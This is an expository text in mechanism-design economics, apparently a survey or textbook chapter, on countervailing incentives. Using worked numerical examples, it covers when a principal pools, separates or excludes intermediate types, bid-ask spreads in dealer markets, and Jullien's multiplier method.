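Martimort and Stole credit Lewis and Sappington with starting the study of screening with type-dependent participation constraints, although Moore had already worked on a labour-market version. The model came out of a series of papers on what regulators do not know. Sappington's curriculum vitae (2025) lists seven papers with Lewis that appeared between autumn 1988 and December 1989. For most of that time Sappington was at Bell Communications Research, which did research for the regional American telephone companies.

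One of these papers, on a monopolist with unknown demand, also ends in pooling, but for a different reason. In Armstrong and Sappington's account of it, the regulator knows the firm's costs, but only the firm knows how much customers want to buy. The regulator sets a price and a lump-sum payment, and the firm must serve everyone at that price. If marginal cost is constant, the regulator can set the price equal to it and use the payment to cover the fixed cost, without knowing demand. The regulator can still reach the first best if marginal cost rises with output.

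The regulator faces a difficulty when marginal cost falls with output, because the efficient price is then lower when demand is higher. A firm with high demand would accept a lower price only with a larger lump sum. A firm with low demand would gain even more from that deal, because it sells fewer units and so loses less from the lower price. The regulator therefore cannot make the price fall as demand rises, and often sets the same price whatever demand is.

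This pooling would remain even if the regulator valued a dollar of the firm's profit as highly as a dollar for consumers, because firms would not tell the truth if offered the efficient prices. In the fixed-cost model, firms would tell the truth if offered the efficient outputs, and the principal pools them only to reduce their rent. If the principal puts a weight of 1/2 on the firm's profit, the pool in the example shrinks to the firms between 1/3 and 2/3, and at a weight of 1 it disappears.

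In a companion paper, *Inflexible Rules in Incentive Problems*, published nine months before the regulated-firm model, Lewis and Sappington (1989) argue that countervailing incentives can explain why contracts have standard terms that vary only in exceptional circumstances. In the running example, the standard term is 2.5 units for a payment of 3.125. Half of all firms get it, and only firms with an unusually low or high marginal cost get anything else.

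## Why intermediate types are excluded

In the last section's example, every firm got an order, and half of them got the same order. The principal can also exclude the middle types. Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, finds that types inside the range may earn a vanishing rent or may not trade at all.

Middle types can be pooled, served at zero rent, or excluded. Pooled types all receive the same quantity and payment, but they may still earn rent, as nearly all the pooled firms in the last section did. A type served at zero rent produces something and is paid just enough to sign. An excluded type produces nothing and receives nothing. Neither of the last two earns rent, but the principal must cover the costs of a firm it serves at zero rent and saves those costs by excluding it.

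Intermediate types are excluded for two main reasons. They may have little to gain from trade in either direction, like a trader who would be almost as happy to buy as to sell. Or they may be fairly good at everything without being the best at anything, so that no order placed with them is worth its fixed cost.

### A trader who may buy or sell

Suppose each unit of an asset is worth 10 to a dealer, however many units the dealer holds. A trader values q units at (10 + θ)q − q²/2, where a positive q is a purchase and a negative q is a sale. The type θ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and only the trader knows it. The dealer sets the prices, and a trader who refuses them gets zero.

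Relative to the dealer's 10 per unit, a trade of q creates a surplus of θq − q²/2, so the first-best trade is q = θ. Traders with a positive θ should buy, those with a negative θ should sell, and a trader with θ = 0 should not trade. A partner in a business about to break up is in a similar position, because they may end up buying the other shares or selling their own.

A dealer who knew θ would take the whole surplus, θ²/2, as a margin. If the dealer offered the same menu without knowing θ, a trader who claimed to be type θ′ would earn θθ′ − θ′². This is largest at θ′ = θ/2, so every trader would claim half its true type. The keenest buyer (θ = 1) would claim 1/2, and the keenest seller (θ = −1) would claim −1/2. Buyers would understate θ and sellers would overstate it, so incentives are countervailing.

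The envelope condition is U′(θ) = q(θ), with a plus sign because a higher θ makes each unit worth more to the trader. Rent rises with θ for buyers, falls for sellers, and is constant where there is no trade. The reservation quantity is therefore zero for every type.

### Why the dealer turns small traders away

If the dealer sells a little to traders in a thin slice of types around θ = 0.4, each unit creates a surplus of 0.4. The density is 1/2, so the gain is 0.2 per unit of width. But the 30% of traders with a higher θ can then pose as members of the slice, so the dealer has to leave each of them more rent, which costs 0.3 per unit of width. The dealer therefore does better not to sell to the slice. In general, the gain is θ/2 and the cost is (1 − θ)/2, so selling to a type is profitable only if θ is above 1/2.

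For a purchase of any size, the virtual surplus is

θq − q²/2 − (1 − θ)q = (2θ − 1)q − q²/2.

For a sale, the traders who could pose as type θ are those with a lower θ, and the virtual surplus is (2θ + 1)q − q²/2, with q negative. The best quantities are therefore

q = 2θ + 1 for θ below −1/2,

q = 0 for θ between −1/2 and 1/2,

q = 2θ − 1 for θ above 1/2.

For intermediate types, every purchase and every sale has a negative virtual surplus. This is true wherever the dividing line between buyers and sellers falls, so the dealer does not have to work out in advance which type will earn zero rent.

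This excludes half of all traders. Those who do trade earn a rent of (|θ| − 1/2)². The trader at 1 buys its first-best quantity of one unit for 10.25 and earns 0.25. The trader at 0.75 buys 0.5 units instead of its first-best 0.75 and earns 0.0625.

The dealer gives up little by excluding half the traders. With first-best trades, the average surplus would be 1/6, and these traders would account for only an eighth of it. Under the optimal menu, the dealer keeps 1/12, the traders keep 1/24, and the remaining 1/24 is lost. Half of that loss comes from the excluded traders, and half from the rest trading less than the first-best amount.

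In this example, the middle types are all pooled on the same contract, which excludes them by setting quantity and payment to zero and leaves them no rent. Nöldeke and Samuelson note that a model can treat exclusion as just another quantity when some no-trade quantity gives both sides a payoff of zero, as it does here.

They also show that in a market of this kind the excluded band always contains the type at zero but never includes every type. Selling to the keenest buyer raises nobody else's rent, because there are no keener buyers, so its virtual surplus equals its actual surplus. The dealer will therefore trade with it as long as that surplus is positive.

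### The gap between the buying and selling price

The dealer can offer this menu as a price schedule, charging 10.5q − q²/4 for q units. The price of each additional fraction of a unit starts at 10.5 per unit and falls to 10 for the last fraction the keenest buyer takes. The dealer pays 9.5 per unit when a trader sells a very small amount. A trader who values the first fraction at between 9.5 and 10.5 per unit finds neither price attractive. The bid-ask spread, which is the difference between the dealer's selling price (the ask) and its buying price (the bid), is 1 here.

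Biais, Martimort and Rochet (2000), in *Competing Mechanisms in a Common Value Environment*, explain the size of such a spread by treating each successive unit as a separate monopoly product. If the dealer adds a margin m to the price of the first fraction, the traders with θ above m, who are (1 − m)/2 of the total, buy it. The dealer earns m(1 − m)/2 per unit, which is largest at m = 1/2. So the spread is an ordinary monopoly mark-up, which the dealer applies to both buyers and sellers.

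Glosten (1989), in *Insider Trading, Liquidity, and the Role of the Monopolist Specialist*, studied a dealer with a monopoly on trading an asset. According to Biais and colleagues, Glosten showed that monopoly power leaves a gap between the prices of very small purchases and very small sales, and called it the "small trade spread". Biais and colleagues find a similar result in their own monopoly benchmark, without assuming a particular distribution of types.

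The trader in the model may trade because it has private news about the asset's value, or because it holds more or less of the asset than it would like, given the risk. A single number θ combines these two motives. A trader that is keen to buy may therefore know something good about the asset, in which case the dealer is selling it too cheaply.

Suppose half of any difference in θ reflects news, so the asset's underlying value is 10 + θ/2 when the trader's type is θ. The first-best trade shrinks to θ/2, because the trader's news creates no gains from trade. The virtual surplus from a purchase becomes (1.5θ − 1)q − q²/2, and the dealer sells only to traders with θ above 2/3. The excluded share rises from a half to two thirds, and the spread widens to 4/3.

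Competition among dealers reduces exclusion, but how much depends on why people trade. Biais and colleagues find that if traders have no private news, competing dealers must charge the expected value of the asset for every unit. In the original example that price is 10, and only the trader at zero stays out. If traders do have news, the spread narrows as dealers enter but never closes. With very many dealers, the ask equals the asset's expected value given that the trader wants to buy. In the version with news, the ask is then 10⅓ and the bid 9⅔, so a third of traders still stay out.

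Glosten's conclusion was more favourable to the monopolist. In his model, competing dealers expect to break even on every trade, while a monopolist averages its profits across trades, which can make the market more liquid when much of the trading is based on private information. Biais and colleagues instead let dealers compete with whole price schedules, and a trader can split an order among them. Their conclusions about competition differ partly because they model it differently, but in both papers a monopolist leaves a gap between its prices.

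### A fixed cost that a firm avoids by refusing

Middle types can also drop out when the principal would never want a small trade with them. Go back to the regulated firm, where S(q) = 3q − q²/2 and θ is a marginal cost, uniform between 0 and 1. Let the fixed cost be

F(θ) = K − 2.5θ,

where K is a constant that everyone knows. A firm spends F(θ) only if it signs.

The reservation quantity is −F′(θ) = 2.5 for every type. Every firm can make 2.5 units for exactly K, because its running costs of 2.5θ are offset by a plant that costs 2.5θ less. Firms with a lower θ are cheaper for orders above 2.5 units and more expensive for orders below it.

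In this form the firm's problem closely resembles the trader's, with an order of 2.5 in place of no trade. Nöldeke and Samuelson point out that in the model in Lewis and Sappington's paper on inflexible rules, every type also has the same reservation quantity, which is the firm's installed capacity.

Suppose first that K = 3. The optimal orders are the same as in the last section: 3 − 2θ up to 1/4, 2.5 between 1/4 and 3/4, and 4 − 2θ above 3/4. But when the fixed cost was concave, only the firm at 1/2 earned no rent. Now U′(θ) = 2.5 − q(θ), which is zero between 1/4 and 3/4, so the principal pays 3 for 2.5 units and no firm in that range earns any rent. The principal earns S(2.5) − 3 = 1.375 on each of these firms, so it gains from contracting with them.

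Now suppose that K = 4.42, so that every plant costs 1.42 more. A principal who knew θ would order 3 − θ units and get a surplus of

0.08 − θ(1 − θ)/2.

The first-best surplus is negative for types between 0.2 and 0.8, so even the first best excludes those firms. The firm at 0 can make 3 units for 4.42, and they are worth 4.5. The firm at 1 can make 2 units for 3.92, and they are worth 4. The firm at 1/2 would make 2.5 units for 4.42, and they are worth only 4.375. Its fixed and marginal costs are both average, which gives the principal no advantage over choosing between a firm with low marginal cost and one with low fixed cost.

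### Where the optimal contract draws the line

A principal who does not know θ excludes more firms than that. Suppose it serves the firms from 0 up to some cut-off. The firm at the cut-off must earn zero rent, since otherwise the firms just above it could take its contract at a profit. Each served firm below the cut-off then has a virtual surplus of

S(q) − θq − F(θ) − θ(q − 2.5).

The last term is the rent that serving type θ forces the principal to leave to the firms with a lower marginal cost. There are θ of them, and each gains only on the units beyond 2.5, because a firm that overstates θ also gives up part of the payment for its plant. At the best quantity, 3 − 2θ, the virtual surplus is

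0.08 − θ + 2θ².

This starts at 0.08 and reaches zero at θ = 0.1. It turns positive again after 0.4, but by then the formula gives less than 2.5 units and no longer applies. By symmetry, the principal also serves firms from θ = 0.9 upwards. It excludes all firms between 0.1 and 0.9, which is 80% of firms, compared with the 60% that a fully informed principal would exclude.

The firm at the cut-off, θ = 0.1, makes 2.8 units, which are worth 4.48 and cost 4.45, so serving it creates a surplus of 0.03. Serving it also adds 0.3 to the rent of firms with a lower θ for each unit of width. A tenth of all firms have a lower θ, so this extra rent costs the principal 0.03. The principal therefore breaks even on this firm and would lose by going any further.

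| θ | Order, K = 3 | Rent, K = 3 | First-best order, K = 4.42 | Optimal order, K = 4.42 | Rent, K = 4.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.063 | 3 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.023 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.01 | 2.85 | none | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| 0.85 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 2.15 | none | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.023 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.063 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |

The menu works only if the excluded firms reject every contract, and they do because each one would lose them money. The contract for the firm at 0.1 pays 4.45 for 2.8 units. A firm of type θ that took it would earn 0.03 − 0.3θ, which is negative for every θ above 0.1. The contract for the firm at 0.9 pays 4.15 for 2.2 units and would give type θ a profit of 0.3θ − 0.27, which is negative for every θ below 0.9. The firm at 1/2 would lose 0.12 on either. By single-crossing, the excluded firms would lose even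 more on the contracts for types below 0.1 or above 0.9.

As θ rises, output falls from 3 to 2.8, drops to zero, and then resumes at 2.2. The trader's quantity, by contrast, shrinks smoothly to zero at the edge of the excluded band. Output jumps because a very small order cannot cover the cost of a plant. Martimort and Stole attribute similar jumps in models of bypass to the fixed cost of the alternative technology that customers can adopt when they leave a regulated supplier.

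The jump also shows why the principal cannot treat exclusion as an order for zero units. Truth-telling requires that output never rise with θ, but in the sequence 2.8, 0, 2.2 it rises from 0 to 2.2. This rule doesn't apply to excluded firms because they sign no contract. A firm that signed for zero units would still have to build its plant, so the no-trade quantity that Nöldeke and Samuelson rely on does not exist in this model.

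A fixed cost does not always exclude intermediate types, though. Martimort and Stole also study a seller of digital services who can supply one unit at no cost but must pay for extra capacity to supply more, while its customers can buy a poorer version elsewhere. If the capacity costs 0.04, customers who would buy between about 0.94 and 1.08 units of the poorer version all get exactly one unit from the seller, at a discount that leaves them better off than they would be elsewhere. Slightly less keen customers, who would buy between about 0.88 and 0.94 units of the poorer version, buy less than one unit and are also better off. Customers who would buy less than 0.88 earn no rent, and neither do those somewhat keener than the group that gets one unit. The seller can avoid its fixed cost by limiting what the middle customers buy, so it does not need to exclude them.

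### When the principal serves everyone

Jullien gave general conditions for full participation. Attanasio and Pastorino, in *Nonlinear Pricing in Village Economies*, set out a sufficient condition that is easy to check. Take the reservation menu, in which each type gets its own reservation quantity and a payment that leaves it zero rent. The principal serves every type if

- the reservation menu is truthful, so that no type prefers another's contract, and
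- the principal makes no loss on any of its contracts.

Suppose a principal planned to exclude some types under these conditions. It could add the reservation menu to its offer. Because the reservation menu is truthful, no type can earn positive rent from it, so the types that already had a contract have no reason to switch. The excluded types would now be willing to sign, and the principal would lose nothing on them. Exclusion therefore cannot do better than full participation.

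In the regulated-firm example, the reservation menu is truthful because it contains only one contract, for 2.5 units at a payment of K. The principal earns 4.375 − K, which is 1.375 at K = 3 and −0.045 at K = 4.42, so the condition holds in the first case and fails in the second.

At K = 4.375, the principal is indifferent between serving and excluding the entire pool, which is the middle half of firms. If K rises any further, it excludes them all. A principal who knew θ would begin by excluding only the firms very close to 1/2. Both principals exclude every firm once K reaches 4.5, so the uninformed principal goes from serving every firm to serving none when the fixed cost rises by 1/8.

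If the condition fails, the principal may still serve every type. In the standard model with a common fixed cost of 0.4, the reservation quantity is zero because the fixed cost does not change with θ. Paying a firm 0.4 to produce nothing is a loss, so the condition fails. But the virtual surplus before the fixed cost is at least 1/2 for every firm, which exceeds 0.4, so the principal serves them all. Failure means only that the principal can't rely on the reservation menu to avoid a loss and has to compare each type's virtual surplus with zero.

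The condition also does not guarantee that everyone trades. The dealer's reservation menu is an order for zero units at a price of zero, which is truthful and costs the dealer nothing. Every trader therefore formally participates, including the half who never buy or sell. The condition rules out exclusion in the ordinary sense only when the reservation quantity is nonzero.

The truthfulness requirement fails in the last section's example, where the reservation quantity rises with θ. The principal also served everyone in that example, but this argument cannot be used to prove it.

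### Why a sunk cost excludes nobody

The principal excludes firms at K = 4.42 because a firm that stays out saves the cost of its plant. If every firm had built its plant before the principal made an offer, a firm that refused would still have spent F(θ), so it would accept any contract that covered its running costs, θq. The participation constraint would then be t − θq ≥ 0 for every type, as in the standard model without a fixed cost.

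The countervailing incentive also disappears, because a firm cannot gain by exaggerating the cost of its plant if the principal no longer has to pay for it. The principal goes back to the standard menu, orders 3 − 2θ units from each firm, and excludes none.

The firms do badly under these terms. The firm at 0 earns 2 over its running costs but has spent 4.42 on its plant, so it loses 2.42 overall. It signs only because refusing would mean losing the full 4.42. A firm that foresaw this would not build, so a principal who wants plants must commit to its terms before construction starts, when the fixed cost is again avoidable.

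### Exclusion at one end of the range

The principal excludes the types with the lowest virtual surplus. Under countervailing incentives, these are intermediate types only if the types at both ends of the range are still worth serving.

Suppose the traders in the dealer example had types only between 0 and 1, again uniformly distributed. The dealer would still sell 2θ − 1 units to each type θ above 1/2 and nothing to types below 1/2. The excluded types, from 0 to 1/2, would now be at the bottom of the range because nobody wants to sell. Biais and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the lowest type should sell and the highest should buy.

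With a fixed cost, the firms at the two ends may not be worth the same to the principal. Let F(θ) = 4.3 − 2.25θ, so that the fixed cost falls a little more slowly as θ rises. The reservation quantity is 2.25, which equals the first-best quantity at θ = 0.75, so incentives are still countervailing. The firm at 0 can make 3 units, worth 4.5, for 4.3. But the firm at 1 needs 4.05 to make 2 units worth only 4. The principal serves firms up to about 0.17 and excludes the rest. A principal who knew θ would also exclude the top end, but would serve firms up to about 0.35.

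If the fixed cost were slightly lower, at F(θ) = 4.23 − 2.25θ, the firm at θ = 1 could make its 2 units for 3.98. The principal would then serve a few firms near 1, a larger group near 0, and none in between.

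## How the curvature of the outside option decides between pooling and separation

In the regulated-firm example with a concave fixed cost F, the principal pooled the middle firms, and all but one of them earned rent. When F was a straight line, the principal pooled the same firms, and none of them earned rent. In both cases rent was highest at the ends of the range. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare showed that countervailing incentives don't always lead to pooling or a U-shaped rent. If the fixed cost is convex, meaning that it falls quickly at first and then more slowly, the principal can give every type a different order, and the middle types may even earn the highest rent.

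### One family of fixed costs

Keep S(q) = 3q − q²/2 and θ uniform between 0 and 1, and let

F(θ) = K − (2.5 + b/2)θ + bθ²/2.

The number b sets the curvature. For any b, the firm at 0 spends K on its plant and the firm at 1 spends K − 2.5, so b changes only what the firms in between spend. With K = 3, the firm at 1/2 spends 1.875 when b = −1 (the concave example), 1.75 when b = 0 (the straight line) and 1.375 when b = 3.

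The reservation quantity is

−F′(θ) = 2.5 − b(θ − 1/2).

The first-best quantity, 3 − θ, is the same expression with b = 1. The two quantities are therefore equal at θ = 1/2 for every b, and b measures how fast the reservation quantity falls as θ rises, compared with the first best.

A fixed cost that the firm avoids by refusing works like an outside option, so F can also stand for the profit the firm gives up by signing. Suppose the firm would otherwise sell to another buyer at the same marginal cost θ. If θ were a cent higher, the firm would earn a cent less on each unit, so −F′ is the number of units it would sell. At b = 0, every firm would sell the other buyer 2.5 units. At b = 1, a firm whose marginal cost is 0.1 higher would sell 0.1 fewer units, the same drop as in the principal's first best, and at b = 3 it would sell 0.3 fewer.

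A negative b would mean that firms with higher costs sell more elsewhere, which no profit-maximising firm would do. For each quantity, the firm's outside profit is a straight line in θ, and the maximum of straight lines is always convex. So the concave case cannot arise when the firm's alternative is to sell the same good to someone else. It can arise from technology, but under diminishing returns, where each extra dollar spent on plant lowers marginal cost by less than the last one did, F is convex. Evans says that Lewis and Sappington assumed concavity to ensure that their problem satisfied the second-order conditions for an optimum.

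### Zero rent without pooling

When b is zero or negative, the principal orders the same quantities as in the earlier examples, and the middle half of firms make 2.5 units each. Only the rents depend on b. The firms at the two ends earn 1/16 − b/8 each, and a pooled firm earns −b(θ − 1/2)²/2, which is zero when b = 0.

Once b is positive, the reservation quantity falls as θ rises. The principal can now ask each firm in an interval for its own reservation quantity, pay it just enough to sign, and still get truthful reports. If b = 0.5, the reservation quantity is 2.75 − θ/2, and the optimal orders are

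q = 3 − 2θ for θ below 1/6,

q = 2.75 − θ/2 for θ between 1/6 and 5/6,

q = 4 − 2θ for θ above 5/6.

Two thirds of the firms earn no rent, yet no two firms get the same order.

The principal orders only the reservation quantity from the firm with θ = 1/4, which is 2.625 units compared with a first best of 2.75. A slightly larger order would add surplus at a rate of 0.125 per unit, but it would also raise the rent of the quarter of firms with a lower θ, at a cost of 0.25 per unit. A smaller order would lose surplus and save no rent, because firms with slightly lower θ already earn no rent. For the firm with θ = 0.1, raising the order above the reservation quantity of 2.7 initially adds surplus at a rate of 0.2 per unit and costs only 0.1 in rent, so the principal raises the order to 2.8, where the two rates are equal.

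The rent is still U-shaped, but its bottom is now flat and wide, and the firms at the ends earn a rent of only about 0.02. If F is the profit from another buyer, the principal matches that buyer's terms for the middle firms and beats them only for firms near the ends. In general, the zero-rent interval starts at (1 − b)/(4 − 2b) and ends the same distance below 1. It covers half of the firms at b = 0 and all of them at b = 1.

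### The first best at b = 1

When b = 1, every firm's reservation quantity is its first-best quantity. The principal can order 3 − θ units from each firm and leave it no rent, because a firm of type θ that claims to be θ′ loses (θ′ − θ)²/2. The principal therefore does as well as it would if it knew each firm's type.

The reason is that all firms are equally valuable to the principal. The first-best surplus, after all costs, is

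4.5 − K − (1 − b)θ(1 − θ)/2,

and at b = 1 the last term disappears. The principal can pay the firm the full value of whatever it makes, S(q), and charge a fee of 4.5 − K. A firm that keeps the whole value of each unit chooses its first-best output, and the fee takes exactly the surplus that it creates.

If b is not 1, a single fee must be low enough for the least valuable firm to accept, and every other firm keeps the difference between its value and the fee. When b is below 1, the middle firms are the least valuable, so the rent is U-shaped. When b is above 1, the firms at the ends are the least valuable, and the rent is bell-shaped. The optimal menu then distorts output to reduce these rents.

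In the two-type model, the principal reached the first best for a range of outside options, between the first-best outputs of the two firms. With a continuum of types, neighbouring firms have almost the same output, so the range shrinks to a single slope of F at each θ. F is unlikely to have exactly this slope, but the principal loses little when it is close. At b = 0.9 or b = 1.1, the average loss is about 0.0004, out of a payoff of about 1.5 when K = 3.

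Lewis and Sappington (1988), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand*, had already reached such a first best for a firm whose marginal cost rises with output. Suppose customers buy a − p units at price p, only the firm knows a, and q units cost q²/2 to make, so marginal cost is q. The efficient price is a/2. At that price the firm makes a profit of a²/8, which the regulator takes as a tax.

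A firm with a = 6 should charge 3 and pay a tax of 4.5. If it claims a is 8, it may charge 4 but sells only 2 units, so it earns 6 before tax and owes 8. If it claims a is 4, it must charge 2 and supply 4 units, so it earns nothing before tax and owes 2. Either lie costs the firm 2. Armstrong and Sappington, in *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information*, explain that the higher tax deters the firm from exaggerating demand, while the duty to serve many customers at a low price deters it from understating demand.

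The efficient price equals marginal cost, so a firm with slightly more demand earns the same profit at that price. This is the counterpart of a reservation quantity equal to the first best, and it holds at every level of demand, as at b = 1. Armstrong and Sappington note that the result may fail when transfers to the firm carry an extra social cost, because the efficient price may then differ from marginal cost.

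The match between the two quantities is also not enough for separation. It holds even when marginal cost falls with output, and in that case the regulator often has to set a single price.

### When firms lie away from the middle

When b is above 1, incentives are still countervailing, but firms now lie by claiming types further from the middle, whereas in the concave example they claimed types closer to it. Suppose the principal offers the full-information menu at b = 1.5. A firm between 1/4 and 3/4 does best by claiming 2θ − 0.5, so the firm at 0.4 claims 0.3 and the firm at 0.6 claims 0.7. Firms below 1/4 claim 0, and firms above 3/4 claim 1.

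For b between 1 and 2, the principal orders each firm's reservation quantity and leaves no firm any rent. At b = 1.5 the reservation quantity is 3.25 − 1.5θ units, so the firm with θ = 0 makes 3.25 units instead of its first-best 3, and the firm with θ = 1 makes 1.75 instead of 2. Low-θ firms therefore make too much and high-θ firms too little, the reverse of the distortions for b below 1.

The principal could bring output closer to the first best, but only by paying rent. Suppose it cuts output by one unit for the firms at some θ and raises it by one unit for the firms a small distance δ above them. Output exceeds the first best by (b − 1)(1/2 − θ), which falls as θ rises, so this change increases surplus by (b − 1)δ. But each firm between the two earns one more unit of rent, which costs the principal δ. The net gain is (b − 2)δ, so the principal gains only if b is above 2.

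Above 2, the optimal output is 3.5 − 2θ, and the rent is

U(θ) = (b − 2)θ(1 − θ)/2.

This is bell-shaped, zero at both ends and highest at θ = 1/2. At b = 3 and K = 3, the full-information menu would pay the firm at 0 a total of 3 for 3 units and the firm at 1 a total of 2.5 for 2 units. The firm at 1/2 could fill the first order at a cost of 2.875 or the second at a cost of 2.375. It would gain 0.125 either way, so it has to earn something.

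The output formula follows from the participation constraints at the two ends. If only the constraint at θ = 0 mattered, the principal would order 4 − 2θ, because each extra unit would lower the rent of every firm with a higher θ. These orders average 3 units, while the reservation quantities average 2.5, so the rent would be −0.5 at θ = 1, and the firm there would refuse. Cutting a unit from any type raises that firm's rent by the same amount, so the principal cuts half a unit from each firm.

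A high b means that the agent's sales to the other buyer vary greatly with its cost. At b = 3 they fall from 4 units at θ = 0 to 1 unit at θ = 1. The principal could match these quantities and pay no rent, but its average payoff would then be 1/6 lower than if it knew θ. With the menu that has the bell-shaped rent, its average payoff is 1/8 lower.

The table gives one example of each case, with K = 3. First-best output is 3 at θ = 0 and 2.75 at θ = 1/4. The last column is the principal's average loss from not knowing θ.

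| b | Output at θ = 0 | Output at θ = 1/4 | Rent at θ = 0 and 1 | Rent at θ = 1/2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.625 | 0.021 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 2.875 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

### Which curvature matters

Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare state their result in terms of the agent's utility as a function of its type. Here, under a fixed contract, a firm of type θ gets t − θq − F(θ). Since θq is linear in θ, the curvature of this utility depends only on F. The utility is quasiconcave when b is positive, so the optimal contract separates the types, and quasiconvex when b is negative, so the contract may pool them. At b = 0 the utility is linear, which makes it both quasiconcave and quasiconvex, and the principal pools. Separation therefore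 requires F to be strictly convex.

At b = 0.5, utility from any one contract is single-peaked in θ, but the rent that firms earn in equilibrium is U-shaped, because each firm picks a different contract. The curvature of the rent is U″ = −q′ − b, so the faster output falls with θ, the more the rent bends upward. Under the rent-limiting formulas, output falls at a rate of 2, so the rent becomes bell-shaped only when b exceeds 2, although pooling ends at b = 0.

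If running costs are not linear in θ, the outside option supplies only part of the relevant curvature. In the procurement model of Evans, a contract specifies the project's final cost, C, and a firm of type θ reaches it by making an effort of θ − C. Suppose an effort of e costs the firm e²/2. This makes the firm's utility from a fixed contract concave in θ, so the reservation utility can be slightly concave (with a second derivative above −1) without causing pooling.

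A concave reservation utility still causes a practical problem, because procurement contracts are usually linear, with a fee that falls by a fixed fraction of each dollar of cost overrun. Optimal effort then rises with θ among the firms held to zero rent, and Evans shows that the government cannot implement the optimal contract as a menu of linear ones. It can do so when the reservation utility is sufficiently convex.

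Curvature also matters when the principal learns something about the firm afterwards, for instance from an audit. Danau and Vinella (2017), in *Contractual design in agency problems with non-monotonic cost and correlated information*, let the payment depend on such a signal. An honest firm breaks even on average, while a firm that claims reimbursement for costs it does not have can expect a penalty. Limited liability caps how much the firm can lose.

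They find that, under some regularity conditions, the principal can reach the first best if total cost is lowest for the middle types. If total cost is highest in the middle and changes steeply with θ, some firms gain from the same lie through both the reimbursement and the signal-based payment. This makes the first best harder to reach than if total cost simply rose with θ. Without the signal, a second incentive usually helps the principal.

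### A test that uses only the full-information solution

Aguirre and Beitia's test for countervailing incentives requires only checking whether the first-best quantity crosses the reservation quantity inside the range of types, without solving for the optimal contract. In the family above, the reservation quantity minus the first-best quantity is (1 − b)(θ − 1/2), which changes sign at θ = 1/2 for every b except 1.

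The test assumes that the agent's utility is linear in money and that each unit paid costs the principal the same amount. It also assumes single-crossing and a type distribution regular enough that the rent-limiting formulas do not themselves cause pooling. The first-best quantity must move with type in the direction that truth-telling allows, which rules out the unknown-demand model with falling marginal cost. The slope of the agent's utility with respect to its type must also rise or fall steadily.

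That last condition has to be strict. At b = 1 the two quantities are equal for every type, so every type meets the theorem's condition, yet no firm wants to lie. Aguirre and Beitia use strict monotonicity in their proof but don't include it in the statement of the theorem. They treat the case of equality everywhere separately, citing Lewis and Sappington's paper on unknown demand.

The test shows whether incentives are countervailing but not the form of the optimal contract, since it gives the same answer at b = −1, 0.5 and 3. Aguirre and Beitia use the curvature of the outside option to distinguish three cases: an interval with zero rent, a pooled middle and a bell-shaped rent. Their claim that the rent in the first case is convex under any truthful menu is too strong. If the principal ordered 2.5 units from every firm for a payment of K, the rent would be bθ(1 − θ)/2, which is bell-shaped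 for any positive b.

Their cases also don't clearly cover b between 1 and 2. The first case assumes that low-θ firms want to overstate θ, but here they want to understate it. The third case's formula, 3.5 − 2θ, would give the firm with θ = 1/2 a loss of 1/16 when b = 1.5, so that firm would refuse to sign.

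## Finding the optimal contract when the zero-rent types are unknown

In the examples so far, symmetry made it easy to guess which types would earn no rent, solve for the menu and check the guess. In general, the principal has to know which types earn no rent to choose the orders, but the orders determine which types earn no rent. For the regulated firm with θ = 0.4, for example, the best order is 3 − 2θ = 2.2 units if the zero-rent firms have higher marginal costs than it does, but 4 − 2θ = 3.2 units if they have lower ones.

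Jullien avoids having to know the zero-rent types in advance by assigning a Lagrange multiplier to every type's participation constraint and solving for which multipliers are positive.

### A price on every participation constraint

Attanasio and Pastorino set out the derivation for a seller. A buyer of type θ values q units at v(θ, q), and they cost the seller c(q). A buyer who refuses the contract gets ū(θ), so its rent is

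U(θ) = v(θ, q(θ)) − t(θ) − ū(θ).

The seller earns t − c from this buyer, which equals v − c − ū − U. Subscripts stand for derivatives, so v_θ is the rate at which the buyer's value rises with its type. The envelope condition is

U′(θ) = v_θ(θ, q(θ)) − ū′(θ).

The shadow cost of a participation constraint is the amount the seller would gain if that type's reservation utility fell by one unit. Let γ(θ), the cumulative multiplier, be the sum of the shadow costs of all types up to θ. Instead of imposing the constraints directly, we can credit the seller with each type's shadow cost for every unit of rent it leaves to that type. The seller then maximises

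∫ (v − c − ū − U) g dθ + ∫ U dγ.

Rent now appears twice, once as a cost and once as a credit. Integrating by parts combines the two terms:

∫ U dγ − ∫ U g dθ = −∫ (γ − G) U′ dθ.

Nothing is left over at the ends of the range, because γ and G both start at 0 and end at 1. We can now substitute the envelope condition and drop the terms that the menu cannot affect. The seller's problem is to maximise

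∫ [ v − c − ((γ − G)/g) v_θ ] g dθ.

The bracket is the virtual surplus, and it no longer refers to any particular zero-rent type. Maximising it type by type gives

v_q − c′ = ((γ − G)/g) v_θq.

The left side is the surplus from one more unit, and the right side is what that unit costs the seller in rent. The term γ − G measures this cost because it equals γ(1 − G) − (1 − γ)G, which combines two effects. If all the zero-rent buyers are less keen than type θ, then γ = 1, and an extra unit for θ raises the rent of the fraction 1 − G of buyers who are keener. If all the zero-rent buyers are keener than θ, then γ = 0, and the extra unit lowers the rent of the fraction G who are less keen. When there are zero-rent buyers on both sides, γ is the weight on the first effect. The seller therefore supplies less than the first-best quantity where γ exceeds G, more where γ is below G, and exactly that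 quantity where they are equal.

### Why γ rises from 0 to 1

As in the two-type model, a better outside option for the agent never helps the principal, so no shadow cost is negative and γ never falls. If an agent already earns positive rent, a slightly better outside option changes nothing, so the shadow cost for that type is zero. So γ can rise only at types with zero rent.

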